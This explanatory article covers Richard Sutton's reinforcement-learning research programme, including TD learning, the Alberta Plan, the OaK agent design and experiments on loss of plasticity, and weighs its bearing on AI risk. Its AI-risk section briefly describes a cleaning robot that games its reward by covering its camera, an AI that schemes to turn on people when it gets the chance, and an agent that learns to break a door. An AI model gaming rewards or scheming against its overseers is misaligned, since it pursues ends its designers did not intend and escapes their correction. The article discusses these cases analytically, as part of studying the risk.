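# The Search for the Computational Principles of Intelligence and Its Bearing on AI Risk

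## What does it mean to search for the computational principles of intelligence?

The search for the computational principles of intelligence, or the principles programme for short, is a line of research in artificial intelligence (AI). Its researchers look for the general procedures by which any mind, animal or artificial, could learn, plan and pursue goals, and aim to build AI from them. Most work in reinforcement learning (RL), the study of how a system can learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Today's leading AI systems, large language models (LLMs), instead draw most of their abilities from human text.

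The best-known figure in the programme is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta in Canada. Sutton first studied psychology, found it resistant to new ideas, and moved to computing. He and Andrew Barto turned RL into a field with a 1998 textbook, work that won them the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, according to the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) profile *Rich Sutton, A.M. Turing Award Winner* (2025). In 2022 Sutton and two colleagues published the Alberta Plan, a twelve-step research agenda whose later steps lead to a proposed agent design called OaK. In July 2026 Sutton left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's company, to start Oak Lab, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. Ineffable Intelligence, run by Sutton's former student David Silver, takes a similar approach.

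### The aim

Sutton aims to find the "general computational principles" underlying "what we mean by intelligence and goal-directed behavior", according to the University of Alberta's *Rich Sutton, PhD* page. The principles are computational in that they should describe a procedure that a brain or a chip could carry out equally well, and general in that the procedure should work in any world and for any goal. Sutton starts from the interaction between an agent and its environment, and defines goals, choices and sources of information only in terms of that interaction.

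The search for the computational principles of intelligence is more scientific than commercial in its aims. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) aims at basic understanding rather than immediate applications of existing techniques. In *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*, Sutton (2022) imagines a science of decision making that would depend on neither biology nor engineering, and admits that no such science exists yet.

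### Principles and contents

The programme depends on a distinction between a mind's principles and its contents. Contents are what a mind learns from living in a particular world, such as that objects fall, that Paris is in France, or what a certain colleague likes. Principles are the procedures by which a mind learns such things, and they would be the same in a world with different physics and geography.

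Sutton's common model leaves out vision, objects, three-dimensional space, other agents and language, which most people would consider basic to thinking. It also leaves out the instincts that evolution built into each species and the expertise that engineers build into their products. It covers only what psychology, AI, economics, control theory and neuroscience have in common.

Researchers should leave so much out because nobody could finish putting it in. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) wrote that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so researchers should build in only the methods that can find and capture that complexity. Sutton and colleagues apply the same idea in their plan, where the agent's initial design should be as simple as possible and the agent becomes complex only through long contact with a complex world. At MIT in May 2026, Sutton thought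 it possible to imagine a core design of about five pages of code, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026).

A thought experiment from Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview with Oak Lab's two founders, illustrates the distinction. Javed asked whether people a thousand years ago were as intelligent as people now. Sutton answered that they were "fundamentally the same machine". They lacked rockets and calculus because they lacked the accumulated knowledge, and a child from that time, raised today, could presumably learn both. Sutton expects artificial minds to share one design too, and to differ because their experiences differ.

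People disagree about whether the common core is the part that matters. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that no animal has gone to the moon or made a semiconductor, so anyone trying to replicate intelligence should study what makes humans special. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who holds that people master skills such as Arctic seal hunting by imitating their elders, since nobody could reason out all the steps alone. Sutton accepted this account of culture but called it a small thing on top of trial-and-error learning and prediction. Sutton said that someone who understood a squirrel would be "almost all the way there". The method of the common model cannot test this conjecture, because a model that keeps only what many disciplines and many kinds of agent share will omit anything peculiar to humans, important or not.

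### Definitions of intelligence

Sutton usually begins with a definition from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. McCarthy wrote in *Basic Questions* that intelligence is "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the ...", and that it occurs in varying kinds and degrees in people, many animals and some machines. The word "computational" excludes physical advantages such as strong arms, which help an animal achieve its goals but are not part of its intelligence. McCarthy answered "Not yet" when asked whether there was a solid definition that did not depend on human intelligence.

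The definition depends on what counts as having a goal, which is unclear for something like a thermostat. Matuschak's *Rich Sutton* summarises a 2016 essay in which Sutton, borrowing from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, says that a system has a goal when treating it as having one helps an observer understand its behaviour. On this view, goals come in degrees, and there is no further fact about whether the thermostat has one.

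*强化学习之父* (金, 2026) reports that at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, Sutton defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, with the extra condition that this be done by adapting behaviour. He quoted the psychologist William James, who held that the mark of mind was reaching a given end by varying means.

The difference between the two definitions matters for the dispute over whether LLMs are intelligent. By McCarthy's definition, a chess program that never changes has some intelligence because it wins by computation. If adapting means continuing to learn, as Sutton takes it to, the same program falls short however well it plays. Sutton's denial that LLMs are truly intelligent therefore follows partly from his choice of definition, and it doesn't settle what LLMs can do or what harm they can cause.

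### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

In RL, the agent is whatever makes the decisions, and the environment is everything else. At each step, the agent sends an action to the environment and receives an observation and a reward. The observation is information about the environment, which may be incomplete, and the reward is a single number. For a chess-playing agent, the action is a move, the observation is the position on the board, and the reward could be 1 for a win and 0 at every other step. Sutton suggested to Patel that a squirrel's reward might have to do with getting nuts.

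That example came with the remark that the reward function, the rule that decides how much reward each situation brings, is arbitrary. This matters for safety because the theory describes how an agent pursues a reward but not which reward to give it.

Sutton divides the agent into four parts. Perception condenses everything that has happened so far into a summary of the present situation, which RL researchers call the state. The policy quickly maps a state to an action, without deliberation. The value function maps a state to a number, the agent's learned estimate of how much reward will follow. A chess player uses something much like a value function when they sense that a position is good before working out why.

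The remaining part is the world model, which predicts what state would follow if the agent took a given action. (Sutton prefers the name "transition model" because much of an agent's knowledge of the world is in its perception.) With a world model and a value function, the agent can plan. It imagines an action, predicts the result, looks up the value of that result and adjusts the policy, without taking the action. The predictions can reach much further ahead than the next fraction of a second. Sutton gave Patel the example of knowing how to travel from California to Edmonton.

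### How an agent learns from its own predictions

The usual way to write "as much reward as possible over time" is the discounted return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the tenth step adds 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, to the return. The discounted sum is the simplest place to start, though several steps of the Alberta Plan use the average reward per step instead.

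The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from it. An agent could learn values by playing to the end, seeing what it got and correcting every estimate along the way. For a game this is slow. For a life with no final whistle it is hopeless. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Sutton developed, avoids the wait by using a property of the formula above. The return from now equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step. The value of the present state should therefore match, on average, the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state. Where the two sides disagree, the gap is the TD error:

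δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Suppose a chess-playing agent is in position A, just before it captures a piece, and the capture leads to position B. Its current estimates are V(A) = 0.5 and V(B) = 0.8. The game is not over, so the capture brings no reward and r = 0. With γ = 0.9:

δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22

The agent had undervalued position A. It does not move the whole way to the new figure, because one experience may be a fluke. It moves by a fraction called the step size, say 0.1:

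new V(A) = 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.522

If the same thing happens again and V(B) has not changed, the error is 0.198 and V(A) rises to about 0.542. With many repetitions, V(A) approaches 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Meanwhile, V(B) is also changing based on what follows B, so the effect of the final result spreads back through the positions that led to it, one position at a time.

The same error can train the policy. A positive δ means things turned out better than the agent predicted, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat the move it just made. In the conversation with Patel, Sutton applied the idea to a founder who hopes to sell a company in ten years. Each sign of progress raises the founder's estimate of success, and that increase rewards the step that produced it.

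TD learning is a good example of a principle in the programme's sense. The figures 0.5 and 0.8 are contents that the agent learned from the games it played, but the rule that changed one of them is not specific to chess and would work just as well for a robot or a squirrel. Neuroscientists have hypothesised that brief bursts of the brain chemical dopamine signal an error of this kind, and Sutton credits the theory with explaining a wide range of puzzling results. This is probably the strongest reason to think that brains and machines share a principle. But the theory concerns only one signal, and the theorists who proposed it took the idea from RL, so the two fields did not arrive at it independently.

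The formula also describes only one part of a mind. To use it, an agent must already be able to tell position A from position B and recognise a new position as similar to either. Sutton and colleagues say that perception is perhaps the least understood component of their agent, and that it remains unclear how to plan effectively with approximate knowledge.

### The reward hypothesis

All this assumes what Sutton named the reward hypothesis, which is that anything we mean by a goal or purpose can be well described as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. If that is right, a general method for maximising reward would be a general method for achieving goals. In an interview that AIhub published, Sutton concluded that a system with such a method is intelligent "almost by definition".

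Other RL researchers treat the hypothesis with more caution. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify what has to be true of a set of goals for the hypothesis to hold, without trying to confirm or refute it. Bowling, the lead author, also co-wrote the Alberta Plan. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list the hypothesis among the field's dogmas. They also list the habit of treating learning as finding the solution to a task, when it might be better to think of it as adaptation. Sutton seems to agree with them on that point.

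Even if the hypothesis is true and a suitable reward exists for any goal, people may not be able to find that reward, and an agent trained on it may not end up pursuing the goal.

### How language models are trained, and where RL comes in

An LLM starts as a neural network with random weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. In pre-training, the network predicts each next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of human text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next tokens more probable. In post-training, developers train the network further on examples of good answers and then apply RL: the model produces answers, a person or program scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more likely. For mathematics and code, the score can come from an automatic check of whether the answer is right or the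 program runs. In GRPO, a widely used method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the model writes a group of answers to one question and the algorithm compares each with the rest. As 黄 (2026) explains in *图灵奖得主萨顿清华开炮*, this saves computing power because it needs no separate network to estimate values. Once people start to use the model, its weights normally stay fixed, though it can still use new information in its input.

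Both camps therefore accept RL. They disagree about where most of an agent's ability should come from and whether learning should ever stop. According to 黄, Sutton said at Tsinghua University in Beijing on 3 December 2026 that today's large models are "learned machines" as opposed to "learning machines". This distinction is less sharp in practice. Javed conceded in the Sequoia Capital interview that the software company Cursor updates its code-completion model from batches of user data, and he counted this as continual learning, though an inefficient form. Sutton's complaint that LLMs have no goal also fits pre-training better than it fits later training. When Patel brought up models that win medals at mathematics olympiads, Sutton acknowledged that these are "in some way" given the goal of finding a proof.

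### What "AI risk" means

Three dangers make up AI risk in the sense that matters for this programme: unintended goals, loss of human control and misuse.

A system has an unintended goal when it pursues something other than what its designers or users meant. A cleaning robot rewarded when its camera detects no dirt could earn that reward by covering the lens. Subtler unintended goals may never show in behaviour. In *Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes considers an AI that would turn against people if it found a good opportunity. He counts it as scheming even if it never finds one and so always acts cooperatively.

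Loss of human control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off the systems they have built. An unintended goal is a fixable nuisance in a weak system, but it may be impossible to fix in a system that can out-plan the people responsible for it. This is why researchers who worry about either unintended goals or loss of control usually worry about both.

Misuse can happen without any fault in an AI system, when a user intends harm and the system does what they ask. Sutton and colleagues acknowledge that every powerful technology can be abused, but say they are convinced that more far-sighted and complex intelligence will be good for the world overall.

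### Two opposed claims

One argument that AI built from understood principles would be safer is that understanding makes it more predictable. Sutton's remarks to Patel can be used to support this. He said that people can have children, who are intelligent, without knowing how intelligence works, whereas the makers of designed minds would understand them and could change them. LLMs have absorbed so much text that researchers have to guess what they already know, and Sutton called them "so uncontrolled, so unknown". He was complaining there that LLMs are a poor way to do science and said nothing about safety, but the point extends naturally to safety because engineers can usually say more about how a machine will behave, and where it will fail, when they know why it works.

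The opposing claim is that the same understanding brings dangerous capability sooner. A working principle of intelligence would tell people how to build it, and one that fits on five pages would be easy to copy. Oak Lab's stated goal is a trillion-parameter mind that runs on 20 watts, about what a dim light bulb uses. Javed told Sequoia Capital that current technology cannot do this, but thought it possible within five to ten years. Proponents of this claim can also use Sutton's premise that the contents of minds are irredeemably complex. If he is right, someone who knows exactly how an agent learns may still have little idea what it has learned or what it will do next.

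## What kind of agent do the Alberta Plan and OaK describe?

The Alberta Plan describes an agent that lives for a long time in a world far more complex than itself, learns at every moment and tries to collect as much reward as it can. OaK, short for Options and Knowledge, is the eleventh of the plan's twelve steps and describes an agent of this kind that also invents its own concepts and plans with them. Nobody has built a full version. Sutton and colleagues wrote the plan in 2022 as a provisional guide to the next five to ten years of research.

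### The plan's commitments

The authors hold themselves to four rules, and much of the agent's design follows from them.

The agent learns only from ordinary experience, the stream of observations, actions and rewards produced as it acts in its world. It has no prepared training set, no teacher who supplies the right answers and no access to the world's inner workings. Sutton and colleagues accept that human help can improve an AI system, but they give it low priority because it typically doesn't scale with computing power. Javed told Sequoia Capital that such a system's experience would still include exposure to human culture, and that the system should learn from it.

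In the Alberta Plan, the agent's algorithms treat every moment alike, a rule called temporal uniformity. The agent has no separate training phase. If it learns, plans or forms new concepts at all, it does so on every time step. The Alberta Plan adopts this rule partly to reduce the number of designs to consider, and acknowledges that some situations may call for exceptions.

Computation is always limited. An agent that must react quickly needs short time steps, which leave too little time to find the best action. The agent therefore acts from quick habits while it plans in the background. A habit can also give the agent more time to plan by having it make a safe, noncommittal move until it finds something better, much as a chess player waits to move until she is sure.

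Finally, the world may contain other intelligent agents, which change their behaviour in response to what the agent does. They may be rivals or partners, and the partners include people who use an AI system as an assistant or a prosthesis.

### Why a big world rules out optimal behaviour

The big world hypothesis, which Javed and Sutton set out in a 2024 paper, connects limited computation with constant learning. The hypothesis is that the world is always far more complex than any agent in it. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that this is obvious because the world contains many other agents. Javed pointed out that even the two largest systems in the world could not model each other, since they would be equally complex.

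According to Amii's (2023) summary of a talk by Javed, the agent would be too small to represent the best policy or value function even with infinite data. So it has to approximate, and Sutton expects the approximations to be severe.

A small agent has to keep learning even in a world that doesn't change, because it can't store everything it needs to know at once. Suppose a robot can store only one number for how slippery floors are. Carpet is 0.2 and tile is 0.8, and the robot spends long stretches on each. The best fixed guess is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.3. Now suppose the robot corrects its guess after every step by a tenth of the error. When it moves from carpet to tile, its guess is at first wrong by 0.6, but after seven corrections it is more accurate than the fixed guess, and after 22 its error is below 0.06. The robot does best by continually adjusting its guess to the floor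 it is on, which RL researchers call tracking.

One objection is that this robot could stop learning if it had a second number and a sensor that tells carpet from tile. More generally, a large enough agent would not need to keep learning to handle a fixed problem. In response, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, treat the agent as a small program running within a larger computation, which is its world. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white squares that change by simple rules, can similarly contain a pattern of cells that carries out a calculation. However much the agent grows, its world is bigger. Under the goal they set for such an agent, one that stops learning is suboptimal.

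The result depends heavily on that goal, though. Lewandowski and colleagues have the agent maximise "interactivity", which they measure in practice as how much continuing to learn reduces prediction error, compared with an agent that has stopped learning. An agent that stops will do badly by that measure, but this doesn't show that an agent with some other goal, such as keeping a house clean, would lose much by stopping.

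The hypothesis also doesn't settle who should do the updating. Sequoia's Sonya Huang told Javed that many newer self-driving car companies had trained mainly in simulation, with good results. Javed replied that engineers had kept finding gaps between the simulation and the road and fixing them by hand, and asked why the agent couldn't do that itself. The question is fair, but the example shows that periodic repairs by people can achieve a lot. The hypothesis supports the claim that something must keep adapting, but whether the agent itself must adapt at every step depends on how quickly its surroundings change and how much the repairs cost.

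An agent that does keep learning must also decide how to use its limited space. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem as taking in, keeping and discarding the right information. Many of the mechanisms in the Alberta Plan are meant to manage it.

### The base agent

The plan's base agent has the four parts of Sutton's common model: perception, a policy, a value function and a world model. The main difference is that it may have many policies and value functions. The primary policy chooses the agent's actions and is trained to maximize reward. The others may be trained for other goals, and each has its own value function to help train it. The agent can therefore store skills, such as opening a door, that bring no reward in themselves.

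The agent's perception, primary policy and value functions have to run on every step, while planning runs in the background, a little at a time, whenever it won't delay them.

The world model learns from states, never from raw observations, so a robot's model would predict that a door will be open without predicting every pixel of the camera image. The model can also predict the result of a whole course of action, including the state at the end and the total reward along the way. RL researchers call such a course of action an option, which combines a way of behaving with a rule for when to stop. "Walk to the station" could be an option, and so could "twitch this muscle once", since a single action is an option that always stops after one step.

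The base agent has no way to come up with useful options or to decide which imagined situations are worth thinking about. It would need both abilities in practice, and later steps of the plan add them.

### The twelve steps

The steps lead from single abilities to complete agents, and Sutton and colleagues try to address each difficulty first in the simplest setting where it arises. They warn that the numbered steps are less strictly ordered than they appear. Researchers need working parts before they can build a complete agent, but they can't know exactly which parts it needs until they have built one.

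Steps 1 and 2 are about representation. In step 1, the system receives a fixed set of features, which are numbers that describe its input, and learns how much weight to give each one as the right weights slowly change. There are no actions or rewards yet, and the system is told the correct answer after every guess. In step 2, it builds new features from old ones and discards the least promising to stay within a fixed limit. To do this well, it must already be able to tell which features are useful, which it learns to do in step 1. Sutton described step 2 to Sequoia Capital as continual deep learning and called it almost the most important step because "it unlocks everything else".

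Steps 3 to 6 apply these methods to experience that unfolds over time. In step 3, the system learns to predict many signals besides reward, such as how much charge a robot's battery will lose on the way home. RL researchers call these predictions general value functions, and TD learning can train them. Step 4 adds control, meaning the choice of actions. One learner, the critic, estimates values, and another, the actor, uses the critic's errors to adjust the policy. Step 4 therefore needs the predictions from step 3. Steps 5 and 6 switch from the discounted return to the average reward per step, and collect test problems that never restart. Many standard RL problems come in separate episodes, like games, and the Alberta Plan proposes converting them to this continuing form.

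Steps 7 to 9 add planning. Step 7 is to work out how to plan for average reward. Step 8 combines everything so far in a first complete agent, Prototype-AI I, whose world model looks only one step ahead. The Alberta Plan predicts that this agent will be "weak and limited in many ways". Step 9 is about search control, the choice of which states to think about and in what order. An agent has time to imagine only a few situations, and the order greatly affects how quickly its plans improve.

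Planning a trip to the airport one muscle twitch at a time is impractical. Step 10 therefore introduces options, which are courses of action that can span many time steps, along with a procedure for producing them. Step 11, OaK, adds feedback so that the agent replaces options and features that prove useless. These two steps draw on nearly all the others: step 2 supplies the features, step 3 the predictions that make up an option's model, step 4 the method for learning the option, and steps 7 and 9 the planning. Step 12 pairs the resulting agent with a person or another machine.

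### OaK's loop, with a robot and a door

OaK forms concepts in five stages, according to MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory that announced one of Sutton's talks: it creates a feature, poses the subproblem of achieving it, learns to solve the subproblem, learns a model of the solution, and plans with the model. The design is also distinctive because every component learns continually and every learned weight has its own step size, which the agent also learns.

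To see the stages at work, imagine a household robot that earns a reward of 1 for each dirty cup it puts in the dishwasher. The dishwasher is in the kitchen, behind a door that is usually shut. (The robot and its numbers are made up for illustration.)

The robot's perception computes many features from its camera and other sensors. One of them is 1 when the kitchen door is open and 0 when it is shut. Nobody labelled this feature or told the robot about doors. The robot built it from simpler features and kept it because it helped predict reward.

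OaK turns the highest-ranked features into subproblems, so the robot now has the subproblem of getting the door open. Stating that subproblem takes some care, because a robot trained only to get the door open as fast as possible might break it down.

Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose a form that avoids this. In a reward-respecting subtask, the agent goes on counting its ordinary rewards while it works on the subproblem. When it stops, it also receives a final amount z, the stopping value. An option that runs for k steps scores:

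r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹(rₖ + z)

The stopping value depends on the state s in which the option stops:

z(s) = V(s) + (w̄ − w) × x(s)

V(s) is the estimated value of that state for the agent's main task. The feature x(s) is 1 here if the door is open. The weight w is what the feature currently adds to the estimated value, and the bonus weight w̄ is one of the highest values w has taken. The agent therefore gets about as much credit for an open door as an open door has ever been worth.

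This optimism prepares the robot for changes in what a feature is worth. An open kitchen door is worth little while the family is away and there are no dirty cups, but it is worth a lot once they come home. By practising while they are away, the robot has the skill ready when they return. If the feature's weight never varied, the agent could learn it once and would have nothing to prepare for, so the feature would make a useless subproblem. The bonus also makes the subproblem different from the main task. With V(s) alone as the stopping value, the robot would just relearn its usual job.

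Suppose it is a quiet week. The state with the robot at the open door has an estimated value of 0.3, of which the door contributes w = 0.1. In busier times the door's weight has reached 1, so w̄ = 1, and:

z = 0.3 + (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 1.2

The robot can turn the handle, which takes four steps and costs nothing. Or it can ram the door, which takes two steps but brings a penalty of 0.5 for damage on the second. With γ = 0.9:

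handle: 0.9³ × 1.2 ≈ 0.87

ramming: 0.9 × (−0.5 + 1.2) = 0.63

The robot learns to turn the handle because that scores higher. This result depends on the size of the bonus. With w̄ = 10, the stopping value is 10.2, the handle scores about 7.4 and ramming scores about 8.7, so the robot learns to break the door. The penalty can protect the door only if the reward's designer thought to include it.

The robot learns the option by trial and error, using the same kind of TD errors it uses to learn ordinary values. The option stops when the stopping value of the current state is at least as high as the estimated value of continuing. The robot can learn about this option while doing something else, because the learning rule corrects for the difference between what the robot did and what the option would have done. It can therefore learn many options from one stream of experience.

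Next it learns a model of the option, which has a reward part and a state part. The reward part is the total discounted reward the option collects on the way, here 0. The state part predicts where the option ends, with a discount for the time it takes. If the robot starts in the corridor, the option ends at the open door after four steps, so the model gives that state a weight of 0.9⁴, or about 0.656. Because the model includes the discount, the planner can handle a long option just as it handles a single action.

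Planning repeats one update, which sets the value of a state to the best that any available option offers:

V(s) ← the largest, over all options, of [reward part + state part × value of the state where it ends]

(If an option can end in several states, the agent sums the second term over all of them.) Now the family is back, and the robot is in the corridor with a dirty cup. Another option, loading the dishwasher, takes five steps from the open door and brings the reward of 1 on the last step. Ignoring any later rewards, the value of being at the open door with a cup is 0.9⁴ × 1, or about 0.656. The value of being in the corridor with a cup is then 0 + 0.656 × 0.656, or about 0.43.

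That is exactly 0.9⁸, the discounted value of a reward that arrives on the ninth step, so the robot loses no accuracy by planning in big jumps. It needed two updates instead of the nine that single steps would have taken. A real robot may send its motors many commands a second, so it would save far more updates.

OaK then uses feedback to decide what to keep. Sutton and colleagues count an option as useful if its model wins the comparison in some state, and so affects the plan. If the family takes the kitchen door off its hinges, the option never wins again, and the robot eventually deletes it, together with its subproblem and model, to make room for one based on another feature. If the option keeps winning, the robot can build new features on top of it, such as whether the kitchen is within reach, and these may become subproblems in turn. Sutton hopes that only the available computing power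 will limit this process.

The plan also includes an option keyboard, on which the agent can play several options together like a chord. In one version, the agent blends the behaviours of options it has already learned. In another, it treats the chord as a new subproblem, such as finishing with the door open and a cup in hand, and learns an option for the combination. The second version takes more learning but looks safer for skills that interfere with each other, because blending two movements that work separately can produce one that doesn't.

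### Tests in small grids

Sutton and colleagues tried the stages from subproblem to planning in two simulated buildings. The simpler one had two rooms joined by one opening, 72 squares in all. The agent started in one room and received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the other. Each step in a field of squares in the first room gave a reward of -1, and the shortest path to the opening crossed that field.

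The researchers compared a reward-respecting option, which reached the opening by going around the field, with a shortest-path option, which went through it. The agent needed far fewer planning updates with a model of the reward-respecting option than with single actions alone. With a model of the shortest-path option, it did slightly worse than with single actions, probably because that option was rarely part of a good route. An option that ignores the reward can therefore slow planning down. The researchers also varied the bonus weight. At 1, the agent avoided the costly squares, and at 100 it took the shortest path through them, just as the imaginary robot breaks the door when its bonus is too large.

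The larger building had four rooms, and the agent moved in the intended direction only two-thirds of the time. Planning with reward-respecting options was again the fastest of the option methods, ahead of shortest-path options and two established ways of generating options. Planning with single actions started slowly but ended with a slightly higher estimated value than any of the option methods. The researchers thought this difference might not be significant, because the plotted values were the planner's own estimates, some of which exceeded any achievable return.

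These tests cover only the middle of OaK's loop. The researchers chose the features themselves, one for each opening between rooms, so the agent didn't have to discover that openings matter. They ran the stages one after another instead of all at once, and they had no feedback to remove useless options. The results support the method for turning a good feature into a useful plan, but they give no evidence that an agent can find good features by itself in a world much larger than 72 squares.

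### Intelligence amplification

The last step of the Alberta Plan, step 12, is to demonstrate that a learning agent can increase the speed and overall decision-making capacity of a partner, which may be a person or another machine. Until then, the plan is concerned with an agent that acts for itself. Making another agent more capable in this way is called "intelligence amplification," a phrase that goes back to the computing pioneers of the 1950s and 1960s.

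The Alberta Plan describes two versions of an agent that would assist a partner. An "exo-cerebellum", named after the part of the brain that helps to time and coordinate movement, would mainly make predictions and build features for its partner. A modest example would be a prosthetic hand that predicts which grip its wearer is about to need. An "exo-cortex" would also form policies and plan, so it could take over some of the partner's thinking. As a preliminary example of the simpler version, the Alberta Plan cites experiments in which one agent learned to make predictions and signalled them to another agent that made the decisions.

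Work on intelligence amplification does not have to wait for OaK. The Alberta Plan calls for an agent from step 10 in the demonstration, and suggests doing this work alongside the other steps. It doesn't specify what reward the assisting agent should receive. That choice would matter a great deal, because an exo-cortex that plans for a person needs some way of learning what that person is trying to do.

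### Sutton's account in 2026

On 19 July 2026, Sutton presented OaK at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. In *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, 胡 (2026) reports that Sutton wants the agent to define its subproblems entirely by itself. In the grid tests, researchers had still chosen the subproblems. If the agent defines them, its designer can no longer list in advance the subgoals it will pursue.

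Sutton also criticised developers who build world models as simulators of low-level physics. In his view, a model should contain high-level knowledge that can be used to answer questions such as "If I take this job, will I be happy?" The robot's model of the door is a small step in that direction because it predicts the result of an option without simulating the hinge. But happiness in a job is a much harder feature to construct than an open door, and the published method starts only after the feature has been constructed.

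Sutton's favourite illustration is a baby at play. The Tech reported that at MIT in May he showed a video of a baby moving from toy to toy and described each move as a problem the baby had set itself, such as making a toy repeat its sound. In Shanghai he told reporters, including one from Yicai, that babies notice when they have stopped learning from something and turn to something else. He thought it would transform agent design if agents could measure their own learning progress and treat it as an inner reward.

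This idea would need to be reconciled with the reward-respecting subtasks of 2022. Those subtasks count only the main reward plus a bonus, and they were proposed because subproblems that ignore the main reward had been less useful for planning. A baby shaking a rattle doesn't seem to be working towards any main reward. Perhaps learning progress could decide which subproblem the agent practises while the main reward shapes how it solves it, but nobody has yet published an OaK agent that does both.

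胡 writes that Sutton considers the OaK architecture complete in theory but said that it cannot be implemented yet. He thought that artificial general intelligence, AI with the full breadth of human abilities, might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years. At MIT, he said he had no large-scale example to show mainly because OaK needs reliable continual learning, which the field doesn't have. Conventional neural networks that keep learning tend to lose old knowledge or the ability to gain new knowledge. As remedies, Sutton proposes continual backpropagation, which keeps adding fresh units to a network, and separate step sizes for the network's weights.

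OaK has gaps besides continual learning. Its agent must also generate useful features and judge them by how much they help its planning. In 2022, Sutton and colleagues wrote that the search-control methods needed for this judgement were "yet to be invented". Sutton told Sequoia Capital in 2026 that no agent in the field had learned a model and then planned with it, though he allowed that someone might find a counterexample. His own tiny grid experiments are one. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions the agent had discovered itself, which is closer to what OaK requires.

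Even if researchers had every part, they would still have to make the parts work together. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) lists ten desirable properties of a lifelong learner, including learning through a single life without resets, acquiring skills before any reward makes them useful, and building plans out of reusable subplans. Many existing methods have one or several of these properties, but the researchers knew of no published evaluation in which a single agent had all ten. They don't consider all ten necessary for continual learning, and they didn't use OaK as their standard, but an agent that worked as Sutton describes would need most of them.

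## How much of the programme has been shown to work?

Several parts of the programme have worked in experiments, though mostly one at a time and in small networks. The strongest results concern continual learning, which Sutton says OaK still needs. Much less evidence shows that an agent can keep its old knowledge while it learns, or invent useful concepts and plan with them.

### Networks that stop learning

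A neural network that keeps training while its data change can gradually become unable to learn, a problem called loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues (2024) tested for it with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They paired up 1,000 classes of image to make a long sequence of tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. In each task, the network went through 1,200 training images 250 times and then had to classify 200 new ones. The tasks don't get harder on average, so a falling score means the network is getting worse at learning.

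In the early tasks, the network classified up to 88% of the new images correctly. By the 2,000th task, its accuracy had fallen to around that of a linear network, which has no hidden units and so can't learn its own features. The step size and the network's design affected when the drop came, but it was severe across a wide range of both.

In related experiments, many of the networks' hidden units became dormant, or almost never active, and others became similar to each other. A network's random initial weights give it a variety of units to work with, but ordinary training uses up this variety and never renews it.

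Their remedy, continual backpropagation, renews it a little at a time. Backpropagation is the standard way to calculate how each weight should change to reduce the network's error. The new algorithm does the same, but it also keeps a running score of how much each hidden unit contributes:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × (sum of the sizes of the unit's outgoing weights)

Here u is the unit's utility and h is its current output. If a unit's output is 0.5 and its outgoing weights are 0.2 and −0.1, its contribution is 0.5 × (|0.2| + |−0.1|) = 0.15. While a unit's output is zero, it contributes nothing and its utility shrinks towards zero.

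Every so often, the algorithm picks the unit with the lowest utility, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The renewed unit therefore has no effect on the network's output until training changes those outgoing weights. Its utility also starts at zero, so the algorithm protects it from being replaced again immediately. In the ImageNet test, this protection lasts for 100 updates. Replacements are rare. In another test, a layer of 512 units had about one every 200 updates.

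With continual backpropagation, the network kept learning well for 5,000 ImageNet tasks and did better than with any other method tested. The researchers also trained a network to recognise 5 classes of image, then 10, and so on up to 100. With ordinary training, this network ended up 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch on all 100 classes, but continual backpropagation removed the deficit.

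The most important result for the programme comes from a simulated ant-shaped robot that learned to walk with PPO, a widely used RL algorithm. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, even though nothing in its world had changed. After 20 million steps, it was failing in every episode. An RL agent's behaviour changes as it learns, which changes the data it learns from, so it can lose plasticity even in a fixed world. When the researchers added continual backpropagation and a slight penalty on large weights, the ant kept improving for all 50 million steps.

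These experiments are better evidence for the problem than for any one explanation of it. Dohare and colleagues conclude that sustained deep learning needs "a random, non-gradient component". But in the ImageNet test, a penalty on large weights, which adds no randomness, was enough to keep the network improving for at least 5,000 tasks. In the ant experiment, the penalty alone worked less well, but continual backpropagation without it was so sensitive to its settings that the researchers presented it only in combination with the penalty.

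The networks were also small by current standards, because the researchers needed many runs of each experiment and a similar study of LLMs would have cost too much. They add that plasticity loss may not appear when there are few tasks. Their results therefore don't show that an LLM would become unable to learn after a few rounds of updates.

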